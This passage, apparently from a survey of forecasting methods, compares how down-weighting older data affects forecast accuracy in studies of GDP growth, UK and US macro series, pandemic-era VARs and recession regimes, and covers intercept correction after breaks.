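Part of the difference comes from estimating a slope as well as a constant when the effective sample size is less than six, as it is with γ = 0.7. The two designs also represent different kinds of change. In the model without lags, the jumps accumulate, so the mean can drift further and further from its old values. In the AR(1), each new coefficient comes from the same fixed range, so old data remain a reasonable guide to the coefficient's average.

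### GDP growth and the yield curve

Pesaran and colleagues also forecast GDP growth in nine industrial countries from the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. This is a regression on an outside predictor, not an autoregression. The data start in 1979, and the forecasts run from 1994 to 2009. The table gives relative MSFEs for forecasts one quarter ahead, averaged across countries with weights proportional to GDP.

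| Method | 1994–2009 | 1994–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimal, one break | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.989 | 0.889 |
| Robust optimal, two breaks | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Window averaging | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Optimal weights, estimated breaks | 0.947 | 1.009 | 1.009 | 0.895 |
| Post-break data only | 1.111 | 1.025 | 1.026 | 1.166 |
| Constant gain, tuned by country | 2.612 | 0.976 | 1.283 | 3.163 |
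| Constant gain, pooled tuning | 0.878 | 0.832 | 1.064 | 0.848 |

Robust optimal weights for one break lowered the MSFE in all nine countries, by 15% in the UK but only 0.1% in Australia. The average improvement over the whole period was statistically significant. From 2001 to 2006, most of the other schemes had higher MSFEs than equal weights, and so did robust optimal weights at longer horizons. The relative MSFE of robust optimal weights four quarters ahead was 1.322 in those years.

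Relying on estimated breaks could make forecasts much less accurate even when the test rarely found a break. In Spain, it found one for only 9% of the one-quarter forecasts, or about six of them, but using only post-break data in those cases raised the country's MSFE by 79%.

The figure of 2.612 for constant-gain least squares comes from three countries:

| Country | Gain chosen | Relative MSFE, own gain | Relative MSFE, pooled gain |
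|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.20 | 16.502 | 1.075 |
| Spain | 0.22 | 11.488 | 1.003 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 6.269 | 1.137 |
| United States | 0.03 | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Germany | 0.04 | 0.952 | 0.919 |
| France | 0.04 | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Italy | 0.07 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| Japan | 0.09 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Canada | 0.11 | 0.837 | 0.858 |

In the other six countries, discounting lowered the MSFE by 3% to 24%. The UK and Spain had the two highest gains. The UK forecasts used a gain of 0.20 and did well up to 2000, with a relative MSFE of 0.711, so they failed only later. This fits the explanation that a high gain made the recursion unstable when the data became unusual.

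Australia had the lowest gain, and the starting values probably caused its problem. Pesaran and colleagues started the recursion from a regression on the first four observations. At a gain of 0.01, those starting values still had more than half the total weight when forecasting began in 1994. Ordinary least squares with exponential weights would have avoided this.

The pooled version uses the average of the nine countries' gains, which is 0.09, or γ = 0.91. Each country's gain was chosen using 40 forecasts made before 1994. Averaging reduced the noise in these choices and removed both extremes, and the relative MSFE fell to 0.878. Pooling did not work at longer horizons, where the countries' chosen gains were mostly much higher. At four quarters ahead, the pooled version's relative MSFE was 1.454.

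### Autoregressions for UK and US data

Eklund and colleagues fitted AR(1)s to 94 quarterly UK series and 97 US ones, after transforming them to be stationary. The series include measures of output, prices, employment, money and financial markets. The relative MSFEs in the table are again the squares of the medians. The last column gives the number of series for which γ = 0.95 was significantly better or worse than equal weights.

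| Series and forecast period | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Exponential, γ = 0.7 to 0.9 | Window averaging | Rolling window, R = 40 | Better / worse at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 16 / 2 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 19 / 1 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0 / 9 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 6 / 1 |
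| US, 1998–2008 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 4 / 2 |

For a typical UK series, γ = 0.95 lowered the MSFE by 7% to 8%, and window averaging lowered it by about 10%. In the United States, discounting made forecasts worse in the first period, made little difference in the second and improved them slightly in the third. The faster schemes did worse than equal weights for the typical series in all five periods.

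The difference between the two countries matches the difference in how many of their series had breaks. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the 94 UK series but only six of the 97 US ones. The test used the whole sample, so a forecaster at the time could not have used its results to decide in which series to give older observations less weight.

Studies disagree about how often breaks harm forecasts. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* finds breaks that matter for forecasting in the vast majority of its series, but no single model that forecasts best. Boot and Pick find such breaks much less often. The UK and US medians are closer to Boot and Pick's finding, since with gains of 7% to 10%, discounting could still have made little difference in many series.

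Results varied widely between series. In the second period, the squared ratio for γ = 0.95 was below 0.0001 for one UK series and 1.82 for another. The medians are more informative than the averages because a few series in which the full-sample AR(1) failed completely pull the averages down.

### Discounting the level instead of the coefficients

Giraitis and colleagues used the same 97 US series to test weighted averages of past values, alone or combined with an AR(1). The weights discount older data when estimating the level of the series, but not when estimating the lag coefficient. Their March 2012 working paper covered 191 UK and US series, but the published article reports only the US results.

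They forecast from 1992 to 2008. The table compares some of the methods with an AR(1) fitted with equal weights.

| Method | Mean relative MSFE | Median relative MSFE | Significantly better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, γ tuned | 0.883 | 0.979 | 22 / 4 |
| Exponential average, γ = 0.95 | 2.000 | 1.015 | 19 / 32 |
| Exponential average, γ = 0.80 | 1.126 | 1.049 | 23 / 24 |
| Window averaging | 4.920 | 1.100 | 5 / 42 |
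| AR(1) and exponential average, tuned together | 0.913 | 0.987 | 21 / 2 |
| AR(1), then tuned exponential average of residuals | 0.891 | 1.012 | 19 / 3 |

For a typical series, the tuned methods forecast about as well as the AR(1). Their means are lower because they did much better for a minority of series. The fixed decay factors did well for some series and badly for others, which supports choosing γ for each series separately. Here the choice of γ used all past forecast errors after an initial period, and the series went back to 1960, so it was less noisy than a choice based on 25 errors.

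The forecasts from γ = 0.95 and window averaging here include no lag, so they do badly on persistent series, in which the latest value is highly informative. Their high means therefore do not show that either method is a poor way to estimate an autoregression. When Eklund and colleagues applied window averaging to an AR(1) on the same US series, it was never far behind equal weights at the median.

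The largest gains were for gaps between bond yields and the federal funds rate, the main US short-term interest rate. For the gap with top-rated corporate bonds, the tuned exponential average had a relative MSFE of 0.073. Forecasts of some inflation series also improved, with a relative MSFE of 0.608 for overall consumer prices. A figure as low as 0.073 suggests that the benchmark fitted that series badly. An AR(1) with a coefficient near 1 already forecasts a value close to the latest one, so discounting could hardly reduce its MSFE by 93%.

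Their simulations show smaller effects. They added a tuned exponential average of the residuals to an AR(1), for series whose noise had a lag coefficient of 0.7. This lowered the MSFE by about 3% when the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the shocks to that noise, and raised it by about the same amount when there was no jump.

### Larger models

Clark and McCracken (2006) reported much less favourable results in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, which compared 86 methods of forecasting US output, inflation and short-term interest rates. Rolling windows and discounted least squares (the regression form of exponential weighting) consistently ranked among the worst. The best methods included averaging several models' forecasts and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards values chosen in advance.

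The results disagree partly because the models differ in size. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. With three variables and four lags, each equation has 13 coefficients, compared with two in an AR(1). Clark and McCracken set γ to 0.95 for inflation and interest rates, which gives an effective sample of 39 quarters, or three per coefficient.

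Suppose that nothing has changed and the full sample has 120 quarters. By the earlier approximation, discounting at γ = 0.95 then raises the MSFE of an AR(1) by about 3%, but that of a 13-coefficient equation by about 20%. Clark and McCracken's rolling window of 60 quarters raises the latter by about 10%. With two lags and seven coefficients, the increases are about 11% for γ = 0.95 and 5% for the window. These figures are probably too low, as the approximation's were in the AR(1) simulations.

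A break must therefore be much more harmful before discounting improves forecasts from a VAR. Clark and McCracken similarly point out that both methods reduce the data available for estimating every coefficient, including those that have not changed.

They also did not tune γ. Following earlier work by Branch and Evans, they used 0.99 for output and 0.95 for the other two variables. At 0.99, estimation error increases by only about 1% in the same 120-quarter example, so this increase alone cannot explain a poor ranking for output. But they forecast later quarters by feeding the VAR's own predictions back into it, so errors in the inflation and interest-rate equations also affect the output forecasts.

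The studies also used different benchmarks. Eklund and colleagues compared each method with equal weights in the same model, whereas Clark and McCracken ranked each method against 85 others. A discounted VAR could beat an equally weighted one and still rank near the bottom if most of the other methods did better than both. Ranks also don't show how large the differences were.

The studies also used different data. Clark and McCracken used the figures available when each forecast would have been made, while Eklund and colleagues and Giraitis and colleagues used revised data. The latter two studies also covered many more kinds of series, and Eklund and colleagues included UK series, in which breaks were common.

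In Clark and McCracken's study, exponential weights did better when used to estimate the level of inflation than when used to estimate the coefficients. In some models, they estimated a slowly moving trend in inflation by exponential smoothing, subtracted it, and used equal weights to fit the VAR to the remainder. They describe the resulting forecasts as relatively good. This method lets the average level of inflation change while using the whole sample to estimate the 13 coefficients.

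## When does favouring recent observations make forecasts worse?

Giving recent observations more weight works when they are the best guide to the next one. They may not be if they are unusually noisy, or if the series is returning to conditions last seen years ago. Even when the old data are obsolete, they continue to affect forecasts for some time under smooth weights, and no weighting of past data can help with a break that has yet to happen.

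### Noisier recent data

Suppose the mean of a series stays constant but the error variance, σ_t², changes. Every weighting scheme is then unbiased, so only the estimation variance, Σw_t²σ_t², matters. At its minimum, w_tσ_t² must be the same for every observation, which gives

**w_t = (1/σ_t²) / Σ(1/σ_s²)**

These are Aitken's inverse-variance weights. If the recent data are noisier, older observations should get more weight. Pesaran and colleagues find the same ratio for a regression in which only the error variance breaks. If the forecaster doesn't know when the noise increased and averages over the possible dates, the weights fall steadily towards the present.

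For example, the last ten of 100 observations might have three times the standard deviation of the rest. The table gives the estimation variance in units of the calm period's error variance. The relative MSFEs depend on whether the next observation is noisy too.

| Weights | Estimation variance | Relative MSFE, noise continues | Relative MSFE, noise subsides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |
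| Inverse variance | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Equal, last ten dropped | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Linear | 0.042 | 1.003 | 1.023 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.159 | 1.016 | 1.139 |

During the noisy period, the next outcome is so unpredictable that the choice of weights hardly matters. After the period ends, exponential weights raise the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 14%. Dropping the noisy observations works almost as well as weighting them correctly.

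Even a small change in the mean can reverse the conclusion. The earlier formula gives an old observation 1/(q² + T_bλ²) times the weight of a new one. Here q is 1/3 and T_b is 90, so old observations should get more weight than new ones only if the jump in the mean is smaller than about 0.1 standard deviations of the new noise.

Noise can do more harm in an autoregression, because an extreme outcome becomes the next period's predictor. Suppose an AR(1) has no constant, a coefficient of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. After 300 ordinary observations, a shock moves the series from 0 to 70. The next value should be about 35, but a second shock of −20 makes it 15. The squared predictor for that pair is 4,900, while those for all the earlier pairs sum to about 400. The estimated coefficient is now 0.24 with equal weights and 0.22 with exponential weights (γ = 0.95). If the forecaster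 knows that the second shock had a standard deviation of 20 and gives that pair a weight of 1/400 and every other pair a weight of 1, the estimate is 0.49.

### The pandemic months

Shocks of this size occurred in 2020, when US unemployment rose by ten percentage points in April alone, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) handle such months in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* by multiplying the model's errors by a scale factor s_t. The factor is 1 until February 2020, takes separate values in March, April and May, and then decays towards 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by s_t makes the error variance constant, which amounts to weighting each month by 1/s_t².

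Lenza and Primiceri estimate the scale factors from the data, along with the coefficients. This is easier than usual because the start date of the turmoil is known. A standard model of changing volatility would fit an increase of this size poorly, because its estimates are based on past changes, which were far smaller. They also assume that the same factor applies to every variable, which they describe as an approximation.

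In a monthly VAR of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, the factors were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. At the end of May, exponential weights with γ = 0.95 would have given these three months 14% of the total weight, compared with less than 1% under equal weights.

Lenza and Primiceri compared three treatments of these months:

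- Including them as ordinary data gave explosive responses to an unemployment shock.
- Rescaling them gave responses very similar to those estimated from data up to February 2020.
- Dropping them gave nearly the same coefficients as rescaling, but forecast ranges that were too narrow, because the model then expected future shocks to be no larger than before the pandemic.

Their own wider ranges depended on an assumption about how quickly volatility would subside. The sample ended in May 2020 and contained no information about this, so they used a prior centred on a decline of 20% per month.

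In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) tested the simpler remedy of leaving out the extreme months. Their model combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series from 1964 onwards. They published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated from data up to January 2020.

In the May 2020 forecasts, the median put GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40% below its December 2019 level when the estimation sample included the pandemic data, and about 20% below when it did not. Both forecasts were much too pessimistic, since GDP recovered to its earlier level during 2021. Leaving out the extreme data kept them from distorting the coefficients, but the forecast still started from April's collapse, and the model treated that collapse as long-lasting.

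From July 2020 on, the model did about as well as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and keeping everything after. When they tried Lenza and Primiceri's scaling in their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the forecast ranges were unreasonably wide because the estimated scale factor decayed slowly. They judged accuracy from plots instead of summary statistics because they had only seventeen forecast dates, all from one episode.

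Later versions of both papers keep their main advice. Schorfheide and Song (2024) still describe excluding a few extreme months as promising. Lenza and Primiceri warned in 2020 that discarding the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022) they warn only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". *Pandemic Priors* uses a method that can discount the extreme months by any amount, up to dropping them entirely, and finds that the best setting removes most, but not all, of their influence. All of these papers give the most extreme months little or no weight when estimating the coefficients, and they disagree mainly about how uncertain the forecasts should be.

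Artemova and colleagues forecast a daily, newspaper-based index of US economic policy uncertainty from February to May 2020. The index rose sharply in mid-March and stayed high, rather than showing a temporary burst of noise. Exponential weights lowered the MSFE of an autoregression by 42% relative to equal weights, with an average γ of 0.85, a half-life of just over four days. For changes in a weekly index of economic activity, which plunged in late March and soon began to recover, exponential weights lowered the MSFE by only 4%, a statistically insignificant gain.

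A forecaster can't tell from the first extreme observation alone whether it is noise, which calls for a low weight, or the start of a new regime, which calls for a high one.

### Regimes that return

Some series alternate between states such as expansion and recession. When a recession begins, the most relevant data may come from the previous recession, but age-based weights give that data almost no influence on the forecast.

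Suppose that expansions of 61 months alternate with recessions of 11 months, and that the mean differs between them by one standard deviation of the noise. A forecaster using a constant-only model is three months into the tenth recession and wants to predict its fourth month. The sample contains 102 recession months, 99 of them from earlier recessions.

| Weights | Share on expansion months | Scaled MSFE |
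|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.857 | 1.735 |
| Linear | 0.853 | 1.730 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.841 | 1.733 |
| Latest three months only | 0 | 1.333 |
| Recession months count 11 times as much | 0.352 | 1.128 |
| All recession months, no others | 0 | 1.010 |

Linear and exponential weights barely improve on equal weights, because most of the recent past was an expansion too. Using only the latest three months removes the bias but leaves a very noisy estimate. Using the old recession months also removes the bias, without making the estimate so noisy.

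Artemova and colleagues build this idea into an autoregression. They weight each observation by

w_t = ρ(1 − Z_t) + (1 − ρ)Z_t

where Z_t is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. A recession month then counts (1 − ρ)/ρ times as much as an expansion month, and ρ = 0.5 gives equal weights. They can also multiply the weights by an exponential decay.

The parameter ρ is chosen by cross-validation. The search starts from equal weights and adjusts ρ until the average squared forecast error in a validation period stops falling. If the model is correct and its coefficients never change, the chosen weights converge to equal weights as both the estimation and validation samples grow.

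The first tests of the procedure used simulated AR(1) series and only exponential weights. When the coefficients were constant, the median estimate of γ was 1 and the mean was 0.995. After the lag coefficient rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the mean fell to 0.935. Once the break was far enough in the past, the estimates clustered near 1 again.

*Forecasting in a changing world* (Artemova, Blasques and colleagues, 2021) reports an additional experiment with the same cycle of 61 and 11 months as the example above. The lag coefficient is 0.9 in expansions and 0.2 in recessions, and the forecasts are for a recession. Cross-validation usually gave past recessions extra weight, while the median γ stayed at 1. So for this series the procedure weighted data by regime and hardly at all by age. The paper gives the estimated weights but not the forecast errors.

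### Industrial production in the Great Recession

Artemova and colleagues then forecast monthly growth in US industrial production from January 2008 to June 2009. They estimated the coefficients from either 25 or 50 years of data and chose ρ using the 2001 recession. They took the recession dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In two of the models, they used a standard criterion to choose the number of lags. The relative MSFEs in the table are the squares of their ratios of root mean squared errors.

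| Model and sample | Recession weight, 1 month ahead | Relative MSFE, 1 month | Recession weight, 3 months ahead | Relative MSFE, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), 25 years | 35 | 1.25 | 31 | 0.71 |
| AR(1), 50 years | 15 | 0.84 | 11 | 0.65 |
| AR(p), 25 years | 32 | 1.49 | 31 | 0.76 |
| AR(p), 50 years | 12 | 0.88 | 11 | 0.65 |

With 50 years of data, recession weights lowered the MSFE in all four cases, by 12% to 35%, and every reduction was statistically significant. With 25 years, recession weights raised the MSFE at the one-month horizon, though not significantly. The shorter sample has only 33 recession months, and the longer one has 85. Giving each of those 33 months 35 times the usual weight cuts the effective sample size from 300 to about 50. In the longer sample, the effective size stays above 150.

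The study also shows that favouring recent data can make forecasts worse. For the AR(p) at the one-month horizon, cross-validation chose a rolling window of only 54 months. Comparing the two sets of ratios implies that this window raised the MSFE by about 37% relative to equal weights on 50 years of data. At the three-month horizon, cross-validation chose a window of about 27 years, which lowered the MSFE by 11%.

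These tests give the forecaster information that was not available at the time, because the NBER announces recessions long after they start. Artemova and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a signal based on the Sahm rule, which indicates a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. For the AR(1) with 50 years of data, the gain shrank from 16% to 14% one month ahead and from 35% to 21% three months ahead.

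Gains were larger for other series. In an AR(1) with 25 years of data, recession weights lowered the one-month MSFE by 63% for the unemployment rate and by 61% for growth in payroll employment. But all these results come from the same 18 months, so they are closer to one success than to several independent ones.

In the expansion from 2002 to 2007, the chosen weighting gave past recessions zero weight. With 25 years of data, this lowered the MSFE of one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production by only 4% to 6%. Most observations come from expansions, so equal weights already work fairly well in those periods.

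### Modelling the regimes instead

A forecaster could instead model the regimes explicitly. A Markov-switching autoregression has separate coefficients for each regime and a fixed probability of moving from one regime to the other each month. It estimates from the data how likely each regime is now, then averages the regimes' forecasts, weighting each by the probability of that regime next month. It needs no outside recession indicator and allows for the chance that the recession will end next month.

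A Markov-switching model also has more parameters to estimate. With two states, an AR(4) has ten coefficients instead of five, plus two transition probabilities, and the recession coefficients depend mostly on a few short episodes. Recession weights are a compromise because expansion months still help to estimate the coefficients but count for less. The 2021 paper recommends weighting when the right model is very uncertain, when even a nonlinear model would be wrong, or when a forecaster has thousands of series and needs a simple method. Both versions of the paper compare recession weights with equal weights, and the later one also compares them with tuned windows, but neither reports a comparison with a Markov-switching model.

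### Slow reaction after a lasting break

When a break is permanent, favouring recent data is the right idea, but exponential weights act on it slowly. At γ = 0.95, the old regime still has about half the weight after 14 new observations. With a long history, the forecast misses by λγ^d on average d observations after a jump of λ standard deviations, and the scaled MSFE is

1 + λ²γ^{2d} + (1−γ)/(1+γ)

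The table follows this error after a jump of one standard deviation.

| Observations since the jump | γ = 0.80 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.111 | 2.053 | 2.026 | 2.010 |
| 5 | 1.218 | 1.401 | 1.624 | 1.827 |
| 10 | 1.123 | 1.174 | 1.384 | 1.678 |
| 14 | 1.113 | 1.105 | 1.263 | 1.578 |
| 20 | 1.111 | 1.067 | 1.154 | 1.456 |
| 40 | 1.111 | 1.053 | 1.042 | 1.209 |
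| Long after | 1.111 | 1.053 | 1.026 | 1.010 |

A smaller γ shortens the adjustment after a jump but raises the MSFE more between jumps. At γ = 0.80, the forecast has nearly recovered ten observations after the jump, but estimation variance adds 11% to the MSFE in calm periods. At γ = 0.98, it adds only 1%, but the forecast is still poor 20 observations after the jump.

Which is better depends on how often the mean jumps. Adding up the squared misses after one jump gives λ²/(1−γ²), which is about 2.8 at γ = 0.80 and 10.3 at γ = 0.95 for a jump of one standard deviation. If such jumps occur every N observations and are equally likely to go up or down, the average MSFE is

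1 + λ²/(N(1−γ²)) + (1−γ)/(1+γ)

This has the same minimum as the earlier formula for a drifting mean, with δ² = λ²/N. When the mean jumps by one standard deviation, the best γ is 0.80 for jumps about every 20 observations, 0.90 for every 90, 0.95 for every 380 and 0.98 for every 2,450. For monthly data, γ = 0.95 therefore suits a series whose mean jumps about once every 32 years.

These figures are for a constant-only model. An autoregression partly corrects itself after a shift in the mean, so its average error is smaller, but a small γ harms its forecasts more because it has more coefficients to estimate. Lowering γ only after a large forecast error can make forecasts worse if the error was noise. In a constant-only model, a single shock of 70 standard deviations moves the next forecast by 3.5 standard deviations when γ = 0.95 and by 14 when γ = 0.80.

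### Breaks after the forecast

If the mean jumps just after the last observation, every past observation comes from the old regime. The pre-break share is then 1 for any weights that sum to one, and the scaled MSFE is

1 + λ² + Σw_t²

The bias is the same for every scheme, so discounting can only make this forecast worse. The table above also shows this in the row for zero observations, where the slowest decay has the lowest error.

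Schorfheide and Song's forecasts of April 2020 came close to this situation. Their monthly data on output and employment ended in March, when the downturn had only begun. The model predicted that in the second quarter GDP would fall by 2.8% and unemployment would average 5.2%. GDP actually fell by 9.4%, and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The professional forecasters also underestimated the fall in GDP but came much closer. They had a week or two more to gather information and could use their judgement about what lockdowns would do.

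After the first post-break observation, the forecaster can add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. This is called intercept correction. Suppose the mean has changed from c₁ to c₂, and the forecaster had estimated c₁ almost exactly from a long sample. The latest error is then c₂ − c₁ + ε_T, so the corrected forecast is c₂ + ε_T. The correction removes the whole bias but adds the latest observation's noise, so the forecast error becomes ε_{T+1} − ε_T, which has twice the usual variance.

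Adding only half of the latest error is a compromise. The table gives the scaled MSFE when one observation has followed the jump.

| Break size λ | No correction | Half the error | Whole error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no break) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Adding the whole error lowers the MSFE only for jumps larger than one standard deviation, and adding half lowers it for jumps above about 0.58 standard deviations. If no break has happened, adding the whole error doubles the MSFE, whereas exponential weights with γ = 0.95 raise it by 2.6%. Averaging the last four errors reduces the noise, but the correction then captures the whole jump only after four observations.

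In an AR(1), the corrected forecast is

c + φy_T + (y_T − c − φy_{T−1}) = y_T + φ(y_T − y_{T−1})

Adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast cancels the constant, so it doesn't matter if the constant is out of date. A change in the lag coefficient is harder to correct, because the latest error contains that change multiplied by the previous value's distance from the mean. If the series has since crossed its mean, the correction has the wrong sign.

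The harm also grows with the horizon. Suppose the forecaster adds the latest error to the constant and applies the equation repeatedly. With φ = 0.9, an ordinary error of one standard deviation moves the twelve-period-ahead forecast by 7.2 standard deviations. If the latest error came from a temporary shock like that of April 2020, the correction wrongly carries that shock into the forecast.

The correction can use errors from an earlier period instead of the latest one. Schorfheide and Song describe work by Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic that adjusts pandemic forecasts by the errors the same models made during the Great Recession. This avoids relying on one noisy recent error, but it works only if the new recession resembles the old one.
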